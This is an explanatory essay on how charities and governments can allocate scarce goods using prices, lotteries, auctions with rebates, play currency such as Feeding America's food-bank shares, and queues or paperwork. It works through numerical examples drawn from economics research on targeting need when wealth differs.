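Such a test would identify Ana at a price of $25 but not at $35. At $25, she would buy the item if someone lent her the missing $5, because she would gain 120 units of wellbeing from the item and lose 4 × 25 = 100 by paying. At $35, she would refuse even with a loan, because paying would lose her 140. Someone with the same λ and a need of only 40 would refuse at both prices, with or without credit, so at $35 the charity could not tell the two apart.

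To test whether the people who pay are those in need, the charity has to study the people who refuse to pay. It can measure their need as carefully as the buyers', or give the good to a random sample of them and see how much it helps. If they benefit as much as the buyers, the price is excluding people the charity should have reached.

Comparing average need can also hide the exclusion of poor people. Suppose that illness is equally common among rich and poor, and that a fee turns away every poor claimant and no rich ones. The people who pay will be as ill, on average, as all the people who came to the clinic, so the fee will look neutral. To discover the problem, the charity would have to compare rich and poor claimants who are equally ill and check whether they are equally likely to pay.

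## How to choose between a price, a lottery and a mixture

Once a giver has some idea of how need and the value of money vary among claimants, it can compare charging a price with the simplest alternative, treating everyone alike. That means giving everyone the same amount if the good comes in small units, or the same chance in a lottery if it doesn't.

### Comparing a price with equal rations

Weitzman (1977), in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity…*, made this comparison for goods that a society wants to reach people in need whatever their income, such as basic food, shelter, legal aid and medical care. Suppose a charity has a fixed stock of coal for a town. In Weitzman's model, a household facing a price p buys

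x = A − Bλp + ε

sacks. A and B are the same for every household. The household's need is ε, the number of sacks it would buy above or below the average for households with the same income, so ε averages zero across the town. Weitzman scales λ so that it averages 1. Poor households buy less because their λ is higher.

Ideally, each household would get the average ration plus ε, which is what it would buy if all incomes were equal. Weitzman scores each method by the average squared difference between what each household gets and this ideal.

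Equal rations miss a household's ideal by ε, so the average squared error is V[ε], the variance of need. Under a price that just sells the whole stock, the average purchase is A − Bp, which must equal the average ration. Each household then gets the average ration plus ε, minus Bp(λ − 1). The last term is the error, and its average square is B²p²V[λ]. The price therefore does better when

V[ε] > B²p²V[λ].

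Suppose V[ε] is 4, so that needs typically differ from the average by about two sacks, and Bp is 3. If V[λ] is 0.25, the error is 4 under rations and 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 under the price, so the price is better by 1.75. In a more unequal town where V[λ] is 1, the error under the price rises to 9, which is 5 more than under rations.

A price also works less well when supply is short. If the stock shrinks and the price has to rise until Bp is 5, the price is the worse choice even in the more equal town, because 25 × 0.25 = 6.25, which is more than 4. Differences in wealth therefore do the most harm in a severe shortage, when the choice of method matters most to the people who might go without.

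The charity can't observe λ, but Weitzman also states the test in terms of purchases. When the price sells exactly the available stock, the variance of purchases across the whole town is V[ε] + B²p²V[λ]. The price is the better choice if this is less than twice the variance among households with the same income. The town-wide variance is 6.25 in the more equal town and 13 in the other, and twice the same-income variance is 8 in both. A charity could estimate both variances from its sales records and a question about income.

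This shortcut assumes that need and λ are unrelated. Weitzman notes that a correlation would add a covariance term, and ignoring that term can make the price look better than it is when the needy are also poor. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 in the more unequal town, and need rises linearly with λ. Many of the households that need the most coal now buy less because they are poor, so the variance of purchases falls to 7 across the town and to 3 among households with the same income. The shortcut then puts the price behind by 1, when it is actually behind by 5.

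Weitzman also assumes that a dollar matters equally to everyone with the same income, so a parent of four who buys little coal because the children need shoes would count as needing little coal.

The most serious omission from Weitzman's test is the money that the price brings in. But he warned that what happens to this money "might just be the most relevant consideration of all", and pointed out that it matters whether it goes to flood victims or to an oil billionaire.

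### Returning the payments to the claimants

In the illustration with Ana, Ben and Cara, the free lottery adds 70 units of wellbeing. The VCG auction adds 15, plus any benefit from the $50 Ben pays the charity. If each dollar the charity receives adds w units of wellbeing, the auction adds 15 + 50w, which beats the lottery whenever w is above 1.1.

The charity could reach that figure by sharing the money equally among the three claimants, whose λ averages about 1.8. Each would get $16.67, for a total of 15 + 16.67 × (4 + 0.5 + 1), or about 107.

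However, equal sharing gives people a reason to bid dishonestly, as Guo (2009) points out in a lecture on *Worst-Case Optimal Redistribution of VCG Payments in Multi-Unit Auctions*. Cara's bid sets the price Ben pays, and she would now receive a third of that price. By bidding $79 instead of $50, she would raise her share from $16.67 to $26.33. Ana could do the same. If either outbid Ben, she would win an item worth more to him than to her.

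*Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste* (Cavallo, 2006) solves this by basing each claimant's rebate only on the other claimants' bids. Economists call the rule the Bailey–Cavallo mechanism, because Martin Bailey had proposed a similar one in 1997. With n claimants, each receives 1/n of the second-highest bid among the others.

| Claimant | Second-highest bid among the others | Rebate | Gain in wellbeing, including the rebate |
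|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $50 | $16.67 | 67 |
| Ben | $30 | $10 | 20 |
| Cara | $30 | $10 | 10 |

The total is about 97, and bidding honestly is still best. If Cara bid $79, her rebate would still be a third of Ana's $30.

The winner's payment always covers the rebates. Each claimant's rebate is 1/n of the second-highest bid among the others, which can't exceed the second-highest bid overall, the price the winner pays. The n rebates therefore can't total more than that price. In the illustration they come to $36.67, which leaves $13.33 of Ben's payment. In general, the remainder is 2/n times the gap between the second and third bids, so with 100 claimants it is at most 2 per cent of the price.

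Ana never gets the item under this rule, but she is better off than in the lottery, where a one-in-three chance of the item would be worth 40 to her. Ben is also better off, and only Cara would prefer the lottery. The case for charging depends on people like Ana, who need money more than they need the item.

The auction with rebates fails when money can't replace the good. Suppose Ana's need is 400, as in the earlier variation, and she can bid only her $20. The auction now adds about 92 in total, while the lottery adds (400 + 40 + 50) / 3, or about 163. A $16.67 rebate does little for someone who needs a medicine and still can't afford it.

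Rebates can also attract people who have no use for the good. A fourth claimant who bid zero would collect $12.50, and the total for the original three would fall from 97 to about 76. With seven such people, it would fall to about 40, below the lottery's 70. The charity therefore needs a closed list of claimants, such as a clinic's registered patients or a building's residents, before it announces the rule. Claimants who know each other can also exploit the rule. For example, Cara could bid $79 as a favour to Ana, which would cost Cara nothing and raise Ana's rebate by $9.67.

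When people make a shared decision, the rebate rule may return none of the money they paid. *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (Guo, Markakis and colleagues, 2012) describes the general form of the rule, which pays each claimant 1/n of the smallest amount that VCG could have raised, whatever that claimant had reported. When the three residents chose between a clinic, a bus and a kitchen, Ana and Ben paid a total of $45. But if Cara had claimed that the bus was worth $100 to her, no other resident could have changed the decision and nobody would have paid. Her rebate can't depend on her report, so it has to be zero, as it would be in that case. Ana's and Ben's rebates are zero for the same reason. Cavallo proves that no rebate is possible when people may value the outcomes in any way. This result doesn't apply to auctions, because each bidder cares only about what they receive.

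A lottery can also move money to Ana if the winner may sell the item to Ben for $50. Each claimant has a one-in-three chance of winning, and Ben would keep the item while the others would sell it to him. The expected total is again about 107. Weitzman similarly says that letting people trade ration tickets makes everyone better off than strict rationing, but that it doesn't necessarily bring more of the good to those who need it most, as in the illustration, where the item always goes to Ben.

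### Setting a price when everyone shares the proceeds

A charity that sees only bids can't do these calculations, because they require each person's λ. Dworczak, summarising his work with Scott Kominers and Mohammad Akbarpour, shows that the charity can use averages instead. λ(r) is the average value of money among people willing to pay r. Surveys might show that people who would pay $90 are mostly financially comfortable and that people who would pay $20 are mostly poor.

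In this example, prices are in hundreds of dollars, and claimants' willingness to pay is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a price of p, a share 1 − p of them buys. Each item costs c to supply. The charity divides its profit equally among all claimants, whether or not they buy, and their average λ is 1, so a dollar of profit is worth 1. Λ(p) is the average λ of those who buy at price p.

If the charity raises the price slightly, every buyer pays a little more. Each extra dollar costs buyers Λ(p) units of wellbeing on average and adds 1 unit when the charity shares it out, so the gain is (1 − Λ(p))(1 − p) for each unit of price. A few people also stop buying. They lose almost nothing, because they were barely willing to pay, but the charity loses its profit of p − c on each of them. At the best price the two effects balance:

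p − c = (1 − Λ(p))(1 − p).

If the buyers' λ is average, the right side is zero and the charity should sell at cost. If the buyers are richer than average, the charity should charge more than cost, and the profit goes partly to people poorer than the buyers.

If λ(r) = 2 − 2r, then λ falls from 2 among people who would pay nothing to 0 among those who would pay the most. The buyers' average λ is 1 − p, and the formula simplifies to p² = c. If an item costs $50 (c = 0.5), the best price is p = √0.5, or about $71. Out of 100 claimants, 29 buy. The charity makes about $21 on each sale, enough to give each of the 100 claimants about $6.

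Compared with selling at cost, the higher price benefits about 56 of the 100. Someone willing to pay only $10 gets $6 instead of nothing, while someone willing to pay $60 gets $6 instead of gaining $10. Weighted by λ, the average gain rises from about 4.2 to 6.9.

The price achieves this even though it selects the wrong people. Need is willingness to pay multiplied by λ, and it averages 33 across all claimants but 24 among the buyers. Nearly all the benefit comes from the shared profit. If a charity's fees pay for good work elsewhere, that isn't evidence that the fees select the right claimants.

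The formula can also give a price below cost. This can happen when illness makes people both poorer and willing to pay more for treatment. If λ(r) were 2r, the best price for a treatment that costs $50 would be about $29, and the charity would have to subsidize the difference from other funds.

### Offering a price and a lottery together

The charity could sell the item outright and also offer a lower-priced chance of getting it. People who want the item badly and have money would pay for certainty, and others would buy the chance.

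To see when this helps, suppose the charity slightly improves the chance of getting the item for people willing to pay r. For each unit of extra chance, those people will pay r more. But people willing to pay more than r would now be tempted to take the same offer, so the charity has to give them small discounts, which add up to 1 − r. The discounts reduce the charity's profit by that amount and are worth (1 − r)Λ(r) to the people who get them. The total effect is

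r − (1 − r) + (1 − r)Λ(r).

As r rises, the first two terms together grow at a rate of 2, and the last term shrinks at a rate of λ(r). If λ(r) never exceeds 2, which is twice the average, the effect never falls as r rises. The charity should then serve claimants in order of willingness to pay until it reaches its cut-off, and a single price does that.

If λ(r) exceeds 2 over some range, the charity would like to favour people lower in that range over those higher up. No truthful rule can do this, because anyone can pretend to be willing to pay less. The closest the charity can come is to give everyone in a band the same chance of getting an item at the same low price. Whether this is worth doing depends on the supply, since a charity with very few items may do best to sell them all to people above the band. Dworczak shows that the best menu never needs more than two options, one certain and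 one rationed.

A second illustration compares the three methods. A charity has 80 coats for 100 claimants, whose willingness to pay is spread evenly from $50 to $150. For the 20 who would pay less than $70, λ is 4. For the other 80 it is 0.25, so the average is again 1. The charity could:

- sell the coats for $70, at which price exactly 80 people buy;
- hold a free lottery that gives everyone an 80 per cent chance;
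- let each claimant choose between buying a coat for $45 and taking a free ticket with a 50 per cent chance.

In the mixture, someone willing to pay $90 is indifferent between buying a coat and taking a ticket, because each is worth $45 to them. The 60 people willing to pay more than $90 buy a coat. The other 40, including all the poorest, take tickets, and 20 of them win.

The table gives the average gain in wellbeing per claimant. It depends on w, the good that each dollar of the takings does.

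| Value of a dollar of takings (w) | Price | Mixture | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 92 | 78 | 56 |
| 1 | 64 | 64.25 | 56 |
| 0.8 | 53 | 59 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 51 | 56 |

If the charity shares the takings equally and loses none of the money, w is 1. The poorest claimants' λ of 4 is well above the threshold of 2, so a mixture can beat the price. This one does so by only 0.25, and the best possible mixture would add about half a unit more. The threshold shows whether rationing can help, but the benefit may still be too small to justify running two schemes.

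The choice matters more when w isn't 1. If administration uses up a fifth of the takings, the mixture is clearly the best of the three. If it uses up half, the charity should hold the lottery. If the charity has a use for the money that does much more good than sharing it among the claimants, it should sell the coats. The charity therefore needs to decide where the money will go before it compares methods of allocation.

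Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers (2023), in *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*, study a giver who can also see a label on each claimant, such as an income band. They find two reasons to hand out goods free or below the market price. The first applies when the label picks out a group whose average λ is higher than w, everyone in the group wants the good, and the giver can't send the group cash. The last two rows of the table show this case. The second applies when people with a lower willingness to pay have a much higher λ, and it explains the mixture's narrow lead when w is 1.

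According to Akbarpour and colleagues, a giver who can send cash to everyone with a given label should never give the good to the whole group for free. They also expect market prices to be best in many settings, perhaps most. When a government allocates public resources to companies, for example, the revenue will usually do more good than a discount. Prices also suit cheap everyday goods, because willingness to pay for them depends mostly on taste.

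Reuter and Groh find that a lottery is never optimal in their model, where the giver can pay claimants as well as charge them but must balance its budget on average. The giver may even leave some items unallocated, because lowering the price enough to give out the last few would reduce the revenue that goes to the claimants who are likely to value money most.

These comparisons assume that claimants can get the good only from the giver. *Topping Up and Optimal Redistribution* (Kang and Watt, 2026) adds a private market. Families with food stamps can top up by buying more groceries with cash, but tenants in public housing usually can't add their own money to get a larger flat. When people can't top up, a small free ration deters those who want a lot, because taking it means giving up their private purchases. Everyone may take the ration if they can buy the rest themselves.

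Kang and Watt show how topping up affects whether a giver who can't pay cash should intervene. Without topping up, intervening is worthwhile if λ exceeds w at any level of demand. With topping up, an offer aimed at one level of demand also benefits everyone who wants more, so the average λ of everyone at or above that level has to exceed w. Suppose λ falls steadily from 2 to 0 as demand rises, and w is 1.2. A programme that forbids topping up can do some good, because λ is above 1.2 for the people with the lowest demand. If the programme allows topping up, the highest possible average is 1, the average for the whole population, so the giver should spend its money elsewhere. When the people with the greatest demand also have the highest λ, as may happen with care for disabled people, topping up doesn't change whether intervening is worthwhile.

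### Whether the income tax should do this work

Many economists would object that a government shouldn't use coats or medicine to redistribute income, because it has an income tax for that purpose. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, two scholars of law and economics, made a well-known version of this argument about legal rules.

Suppose people differ only in how much they can earn, and the government offers cheap heating to anyone on a low income. Someone who earns more loses the discount, which discourages work much as a tax would. Some people also use more heating than they would if they received cash instead. A tax that paid for cash benefits could make the same transfer without this second loss.

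The economists Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz proved a result of this kind in 1976. Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design*, ask whether it survives when people also differ in what they want to buy. They find that the income tax is still enough if three conditions hold:

1. People's tastes don't affect how much an extra dollar is worth to them when goods sell at cost.
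2. The government's concern for a person depends only on their ability to earn.
3. Tastes are statistically unrelated to the ability to earn.

The government should let goods sell at cost when all these conditions hold. If any one fails, changing some prices can improve on the best income tax.

Illness easily breaks the first condition. Two cleaners may earn the same wage while one spends half of hers on medicine. An extra dollar is worth more to her, but the tax office sees only that their incomes are the same. A subsidy for medicine would go mostly to her. Doligalski and colleagues find that, in the version of the model where people must keep enough money to subsist, the government should subsidise small purchases of such a good and tax large ones. It could do this by giving everyone a basic amount free and taxing anything they buy beyond that.

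If the second or third condition fails, the government should tax a good whose buyers have a below-average λ and subsidise one whose buyers have an above-average λ. The $71 price for an item that costs $50 follows the same logic. In that illustration, willingness to pay was higher among the rich, which violates the third condition, so a price above cost can be right even for a government with a well-designed income tax.

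Doligalski and colleagues allow only two levels of earning ability, and people at the lower level can't earn anything. This makes the model solvable, but it leaves the size of the benefit in a real economy unknown. The objection also remains strong for goods that people buy more of simply because they are richer. For example, a city that wants to promote equality would do better to charge for yacht berths and spend the money on the poor than to give the berths away.

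For a charity with no power to tax, the objection becomes a question of whether to give cash instead of goods. If the charity knows who is poor and can pay them, it should compare giving them a coat with selling the coat and giving them the money. If it doesn't know who is poor, a cash grant attracts everyone, while a second-hand coat attracts mainly people who are cold.

### Banning payments

Many governments go further than setting a low price and ban payment altogether, as nearly all do for human organs. Huesmann and Wambach (2025), in *When Money Shouldn’t Buy*, ask when a ban is a good way to make access independent of wealth. They call an allocation *discrimination-free* if who gets what doesn't depend on anyone's wealth.

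A ban guarantees this in their model, but a price can sometimes do so too. Suppose every claimant's need is either 40 or 120, and λ varies between 1 and 2. People with the low need would pay between $20 and $40, and people with the high need between $60 and $120, so a fee of $50 separates the two groups whatever their wealth. But if λ ranges from 0.5 to 4, the claimants can include both Ben and Ana, and no fee would deter Ben without also deterring Ana.

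The example also depends on the gap between 40 and 120. Claimants with a need of 80 would be willing to pay between $40 and $80 as λ varied between 1 and 2, so whether they paid the $50 would depend on their wealth. Huesmann and Wambach prove that a ban on payments rules out some otherwise achievable discrimination-free allocations only if inequality is low and there are gaps of this kind in how much people benefit. When inequality is high, any discrimination-free allocation that a truthful rule can achieve can also be achieved without payments.

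Huesmann and Wambach's result supports a ban if the giver's aim is equal access. It doesn't show that a ban maximises total wellbeing, and the two aims can conflict. They acknowledge that under high inequality a ban prevents trades that would benefit both a rich person and a poor one, and they accept this loss because such trades depend on wealth. In the first illustration, Ana gains 67 from the auction with rebates and only 40 from the lottery. A ban meant to protect her from Ben's greater wealth would also stop her from receiving rebates funded by his payment. It would help her only if she wouldn't receive the proceeds anyway, or if she needed the item so badly that no realistic rebate could make up for losing it.

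Knowing everyone's wealth would be of limited help to a giver. Huesmann and Wambach show that, when needs vary without gaps, an allocation can be both efficient and discrimination-free only if the rule is equivalent to first making everyone equally wealthy and then selling the good at a price. Charging the rich more while leaving some inequality in place can't achieve both.

A ban on payment also has to prevent payments outside the scheme. Forbidding fees at a public school won't make access to education independent of wealth if rich families can pay for a private school or bribe an official.

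## How to screen without money: play currency, waiting and effort

A giver who bans payment can screen claimants by asking them to give up something other than money, instead of running a lottery. An allowance of *play currency*, which people can spend only inside the scheme, makes them give up one good to get another. A queue or a long form makes them give up time and effort.

### What an allowance reveals

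Suppose, as an illustration, that the charity has one coat and one pair of boots, and that the three claimants would gain these amounts from them:

| Claimant | Coat | Boots |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 120 | 45 |
| Ben | 40 | 15 |
| Cara | 50 | 90 |

The charity gives each of them 100 points. The coat costs 200 points and the boots cost 100, and a claimant without enough points for an item can buy a chance of it. Each can have either the boots for certain or a half chance of the coat. Ana and Ben choose the half chance, which is worth 60 to Ana and 20 to Ben. Cara takes the boots, which are worth 90 to her. The expected total is 60 + 20 + 90 = 170. Two free lotteries open to everyone would give an expected 70 for the coat and 50 for the boots, or 120 in total. A giver who could see every need would reach 210.

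In a cash auction, Ben would have outbid Ana for the coat. With points, she has the same chance as he does, because the charity decides how much each can spend. The allowance also gets the boots to Cara, since nobody can bid all their points on both items.

But Ana needs each item three times as much as Ben does, so they rank every combination alike, just as Ben and Dora ranked every cash offer alike. Ana and Ben therefore spend their points identically. Points only show how much a claimant wants one thing relative to another, so someone who needs everything badly spends them like someone who would quite like everything.

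If the coat were the only item, all three would spend their whole allowance on it, and the scheme would become a lottery.

Economists call this arrangement a *competitive equilibrium with equal incomes*. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed it in 1979 for assigning people to positions. *Targeting Without Transfers* (Tokarski, 2026) shows that with many claimants, a giver can reach the same allocation without points by holding a separate draw for each good and letting each person enter only one. Ana and Ben would enter the draw for the coat, and Cara would enter the draw for the boots.

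### Saving points for another day

When the giver hands out the same good repeatedly, claimants can save their tokens. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a motorway with a few fast lanes, where drivers bid tokens for access each day. The highest bidders get access and hand over tokens, which the operator shares among all the drivers at the end of the day. A driver with time to spare can save tokens and bid high on a day when she is late for a flight.

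Elokda and colleagues prefer tokens partly because cash tolls meet so much resistance. Californians call their paid express lanes "Lexus lanes". Vickrey first proposed congestion pricing for New York's subway in 1952, but Manhattan did not charge drivers a congestion toll until January 2025, and the peak rate was then $9 instead of the planned $15.

A driver's token spending shows which of their days are more urgent than their others. A nurse who is desperate to get to work every morning has no more tokens than a man who finds traffic mildly boring every morning, so both will use the fast lane about equally often. Elokda and colleagues accept this and judge a scheme by its *Nash welfare*, the product of everyone's long-run gains. Multiplying all of one person's gains by eight doesn't change which scheme has the largest product. This standard is sensible for a designer who doubts that urgency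 can be compared between people, but not for a giver who wants to maximise total wellbeing.

Saving credits works less well when people share the good. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (Onyeze, Lin and colleagues, 2025) considers research groups that use credits to decide when to run a shared telescope. A group that expects the others to want a session can pretend not to want it, let the others spend their credits, and use the data anyway. The remedy is to exclude some groups, for instance by giving them the data late. A charity could hardly exclude some residents from the benefits of a clinic that serves a whole street.

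### Food banks that bid with shares

Feeding America, a large US charity, distributes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks. In *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*, Prendergast (2017) describes how the charity came to use a play currency that he helped design.

Until 2005 Feeding America allocated food through a queue. It measured each food bank's need by a figure called the Goal Factor, roughly the number of poor people in the area compared with the national average. The next truckload went to the food bank that had received the least relative to this figure. The queue distributed pounds of food in proportion to measured need, but the food was often the wrong kind. Food banks got about three-quarters of their supplies elsewhere, and Feeding America didn't know what they already had. For example, it offered potatoes to a food bank in Idaho that already had a warehouse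 full of them.

Selling the food would have shown who wanted potatoes. Feeding America feared, however, that each bank's budget would then depend on its skill at raising funds and the wealth of its area. The committee that redesigned the system settled on a currency of "shares" instead:

1. Each food bank receives shares in proportion to its Goal Factor.
2. The banks bid for about 50 truckloads a day, in sealed auctions held twice each weekday. The highest bidder wins and pays its bid.
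3. At midnight the charity hands the day's spent shares back to all the banks, again in proportion to the Goal Factor. If the banks have spent 10,000 shares, one with 1 per cent of the total Goal Factor gets 100.
4. When the supply of food grows by 5 per cent, so does the number of shares. This keeps prices steady enough for past prices to guide bids.

Prendergast argued for second-price auctions, which make honest bidding easier, but others in the group preferred the clarity of paying what you bid. The charity also lets smaller banks borrow shares without interest and split a truckload with others. A bank can bid below zero for a load that nobody wants, and the charity then pays it up to 2,000 shares to take the food. Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025) reports that the auctions continue and that the charity still redistributes the shares every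 day.

The bids showed how poorly the old system had matched what the food banks wanted. Between 2005 and 2011, a pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Produce was cheap because food banks already had so much of it from local donors that another truckload was worth little to them.

Banks with generous local donors spent their shares on small amounts of cereal and pasta, and the others bought cheap food in bulk. Prendergast counts a bank as "food poor" if it bought less of the expensive food than average. These banks got 66 per cent more of the cheap food and 10 per cent more of the expensive food than under the queue. They gained on both because the food-rich banks left many of their shares unspent, which lowered prices for everyone else.

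In *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, Prendergast (2022) reports that small food banks got 72 per cent more pounds of food per client than large ones. He estimates that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21 per cent, or $115 million a year, and that the banks saved another $16 million a year by collecting food closer to home. Donations rose by more than 100 million pounds.

The estimates of value depend on a model of what the food banks wanted. Prendergast (2016), in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, an earlier draft, put the gain at about 9 per cent of all the food in the wider system, or some 260 million pounds of food a year. Altmann, another economist who has modelled the bidding, puts the rise in welfare at 17.1 per cent. The growth in donations was measured by comparing supply before and after the change, with no comparison group of food banks that kept the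 old system. The timing is consistent with the new system having caused the growth, since supply rose by about 50 million pounds in the first seven months, on a base of about 140 million.

The play-currency auctions show which food each bank wants, but they mostly don't identify the neediest banks. The Goal Factor, which is based on poverty and population figures, determines how much each bank can spend. A giver needs a measure like this from outside the scheme to judge need.

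Some food-rich banks left shares unspent. They would have had no reason to do so if they had only shares to lose, but each bank also pays to collect the food it wins, and Prendergast suggests that this may be why they held back. Under the queue, a bank with 10 per cent more measured need received about 10 per cent more pounds of food. Under the auctions it received only 4.3 per cent more, because larger banks bought better food or didn't spend. The cost of trucking may thus have revealed something about the size of their needs that shares alone would have hidden.

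Prendergast attributes the success to two unusual features. More than a million pounds of food arrives each day, so a bank that saves its shares soon finds something it wants. The banks also expect to bid for years. Neither feature applies to Ana, who wants one coat this winter.

### When accepting a mixture signals greater need

An allowance can reveal a little about the size of people's needs if needier people are less choosy. Tokarski cites evidence that lower-income American households are less selective when they apply for affordable housing. They will give up the chance of a preferred flat for a better chance of getting any flat.

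Suppose the charity has 1,000 sacks of coal and 1,000 sacks of food for 100 households. Fifty households are badly short of both. Half of these prefer coal and half prefer food. Each sack of the kind they prefer adds 10 units of wellbeing, and each sack of the other kind adds 9. The other 50 households are short of only one thing, 25 of coal and 25 of food. Each sack of what they lack adds 6 units, and the other kind adds nothing.

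With equal points, every household takes 20 sacks of its preferred kind. The needier households gain 200 units each and the others 120, for an average of 160. If the charity instead offers a choice between 14 sacks of one kind and a bundle of 13 sacks of each, the needier households take the bundle, which is worth 13 × 19 = 247 to them. The others take the 14 sacks, because 14 × 6 = 84 is more than the 13 × 6 = 78 they would get from the bundle. The charity uses the same stock, and the average gain rises to 165.5.

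The drawback is that the charity gives the needier households some of what they want less. If each sack of their second choice added 7 units instead of 9, the bundle would be worth only 221 to them and the average would fall to 152.5. The mixture would then waste too much, even though they would still be the needier group.

Tokarski proves that with two kinds of goods, the best scheme never needs more than two single-good options and one bundle. He also shows that if the goods are equally plentiful and equally popular, the bundle doesn't help when people with stronger preferences also get at least as much from their favourite good. It may help when the less choosy people are needier, but only if the difference in need is large enough to outweigh the waste.

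The charity must also stop people from swapping. Otherwise a household that wants only coal would take the bundle and trade its food for more coal.

No similar device rewards choosy people. Tokarski's example is a family that insists on a bilingual school because of a child's particular needs. The school system can let such families put everything on one option, but it can't offer an extra that only choosy families would accept.

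For Feeding America, he suggests auctioning mixed assortments alongside single loads. The assortments should sell at a discount, which would help food banks that have few local donors and will take almost anything. He also finds that adjusting budgets is rarely the best way to use what a giver knows about different groups. When everyone faces the same prices, doubling a group's budget offers it twice as much of every good, though it may need much more of one and no more of another.

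People often agree about which options are best and differ only in how much the difference matters. Ortoleva, Safonov and Yariv (2021), in *Who Cares More?*, study such cases, including medical appointments that everyone wants early, and find that a planner can separate patient from impatient people by offering a gamble. Suppose a clinic offers either a certain appointment in four weeks or a coin toss between today and twelve weeks from now. Someone whose benefit halves with each week of delay would choose the coin toss, because it keeps 50 per cent of the original benefit on average, while the certain appointment keeps about 6 per cent. Someone whose benefit shrinks by 5 per cent a week would choose the certain appointment, which keeps 81 per cent, compared with an average of 77 per cent for the coin toss.

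Ortoleva and colleagues show that some menu of this kind always beats giving everyone the same chances. But the clinic learns only how quickly each patient's benefit fades. For example, a man who wants a travel vaccination before Friday's flight and a woman whose infection is spreading would both choose the coin toss.

### Paying with time

A queue can reveal information about need that an allowance can't, because people could use the hours they spend waiting for something else. In the single-item example, suppose Ana would pay $5 to avoid an hour's wait, Cara $30 and Ben $80. Multiplying each amount by that person's λ gives the harm an hour's wait does to them.

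| Claimant | Need | Harm from an hour's wait | Longest wait worth making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 120 | 20 | 6 hours |
| Ben | 40 | 40 | 1 hour |
| Cara | 50 | 30 | 1 hour 40 minutes |

If the charity requires a wait of an hour and three-quarters, only Ana comes, whereas a fee would have favoured Ben. She loses 35 units by waiting and ends up 85 ahead, compared with 70 on average from the lottery.

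Waiting doesn't necessarily harm the rich more than the poor. Ben would pay 16 times as much as Ana to avoid an hour's wait, but each dollar matters an eighth as much to him, so the hour harms him only twice as much. If Ana would instead pay $15 to avoid it, perhaps because she would lose a shift, the hour would harm her more than him. Waiting favours the poor only if the dollar value of time rises faster with wealth than λ falls.

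Economists usually assume that richer people place a higher value on their time. *Equitable screening* (Tokarski, 2024) builds this assumption into a model and supports it with a 2016 study by Pascaline Dupas and colleagues, who compared prices with *ordeals*, meaning burdens such as waiting or travelling. Prices and ordeals selected different people, in a pattern consistent with richer households valuing their time more. This is evidence about how people trade time against money. To draw conclusions about wellbeing, a giver still has to judge how much a dollar matters to each person.

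### Why a free lottery can beat a queue

The charity could spend the $50 Ben paid in the auction, but nobody gains the hour and three-quarters Ana loses by waiting. The computer scientists Jason Hartline and Tim Roughgarden called this kind of loss *money burning* in 2008, according to *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (Cai, Li and Wu, 2026). A queue is worthwhile only if the people it selects have needs great enough to make up for the time lost.

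A simple comparison shows when it does. Suppose a wait harms everyone equally, by c units, and that just enough people are willing to bear it to use up the supply. Each of them gains their need minus c. A lottery for the same number of items gives each winner, on average, the average need of all claimants. The queue is therefore better only when

average need of those who wait − c > average need of everyone.

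In the example of Ana, Ben and Cara, the wait would have to do 50 units of harm to keep Cara away. Ana would then gain 120 − 50 = 70, exactly what the lottery gives. The queue did better earlier only because an hour harmed Ana less than it harmed Cara.

Now suppose needs are spread evenly between 0 and 200 and the charity can serve a quarter of the claimants. To turn away the other three-quarters, the wait has to cancel out 150 units of benefit. Those who remain have an average need of 175, so they gain an average of 25 after the wait, while lottery winners would gain an average of 100. The queue selects the neediest claimants, but waiting uses up most of their benefit.

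Screening by waiting or effort does much better when a few people need the good far more than anyone else. If one claimant in ten has a need of 1,000 and the rest have a need of 10, a wait with a burden slightly above 10 gives the items to the neediest tenth, who gain almost 990 each. A lottery would bring its winners 109 on average. A short form may be well worth the nuisance if it discourages casual applicants for a life-saving drug, but making people queue overnight for a food parcel probably isn't worthwhile.

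These figures assume that people can tell in advance whether waiting is worthwhile. In a real queue, some claimants wait for hours and go home with nothing, and their lost time is another drawback of queuing.

### Letting claimants choose between a fee and a wait

Since fees favour the rich and waits may favour the poor, a giver can use both. Tokarski (2024) models when a government can treat equally deserving people equally, counting a person as more deserving if they need the good more or have less money. With fees alone, the government can do this only by giving everyone the same amount. Waiting alone favours the poor, as it should, but by too much or too little except by coincidence. With both, the government can carry out any rule that gives more to those who deserve more.

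Suppose for simplicity that the charity wants everyone with a need above 100 to get the item, whatever their wealth, and offers three ways to get it. The table shows how much each way would harm each of the three claimants, using the same values of time and money as before.

| Way to get the item | Ana | Cara | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait 5 hours | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| Wait 2½ hours and pay $25 | 150 | 100 | 112.5 |
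| Pay $200 | 800 | 200 | 100 |

Each claimant has one option with a burden of 100 units, so each would apply only if their need exceeded 100. If waiting were the only option, someone in Ben's circumstances would have to need the item twice as much as someone in Ana's before applying. If the fee were the only option, someone in Ana's circumstances would have to need it eight times as much as someone in Ben's.

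Equal treatment greatly reduces Ana's gain. She is the only claimant whose need exceeds 100, yet she ends up just 20 units better off after five hours in line, compared with 85 after the shorter wait. The burden is also uneven because a rich claimant's $200 can pay for something useful, while Ana's five hours can't.

The menu also relies on waiting being easier for claimants who find paying harder. Tokarski notes that two arbitrary burdens wouldn't work. If some poor claimants find waiting as hard as paying, neither option suits them.

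### Delays, forms and the people they keep away

Waiting can mean standing outside an office or spending weeks on a list, and the two have different effects. *Screening with Tolls and Damages* (Tokarski, 2025) classes the first as a *toll*, a burden on the claimant that is separate from the good, and the second as a *damage*, which makes the good itself worth less. Fees, paperwork and trips to a distant office are also tolls. Other damages include poor quality and limits on how people can use the good.

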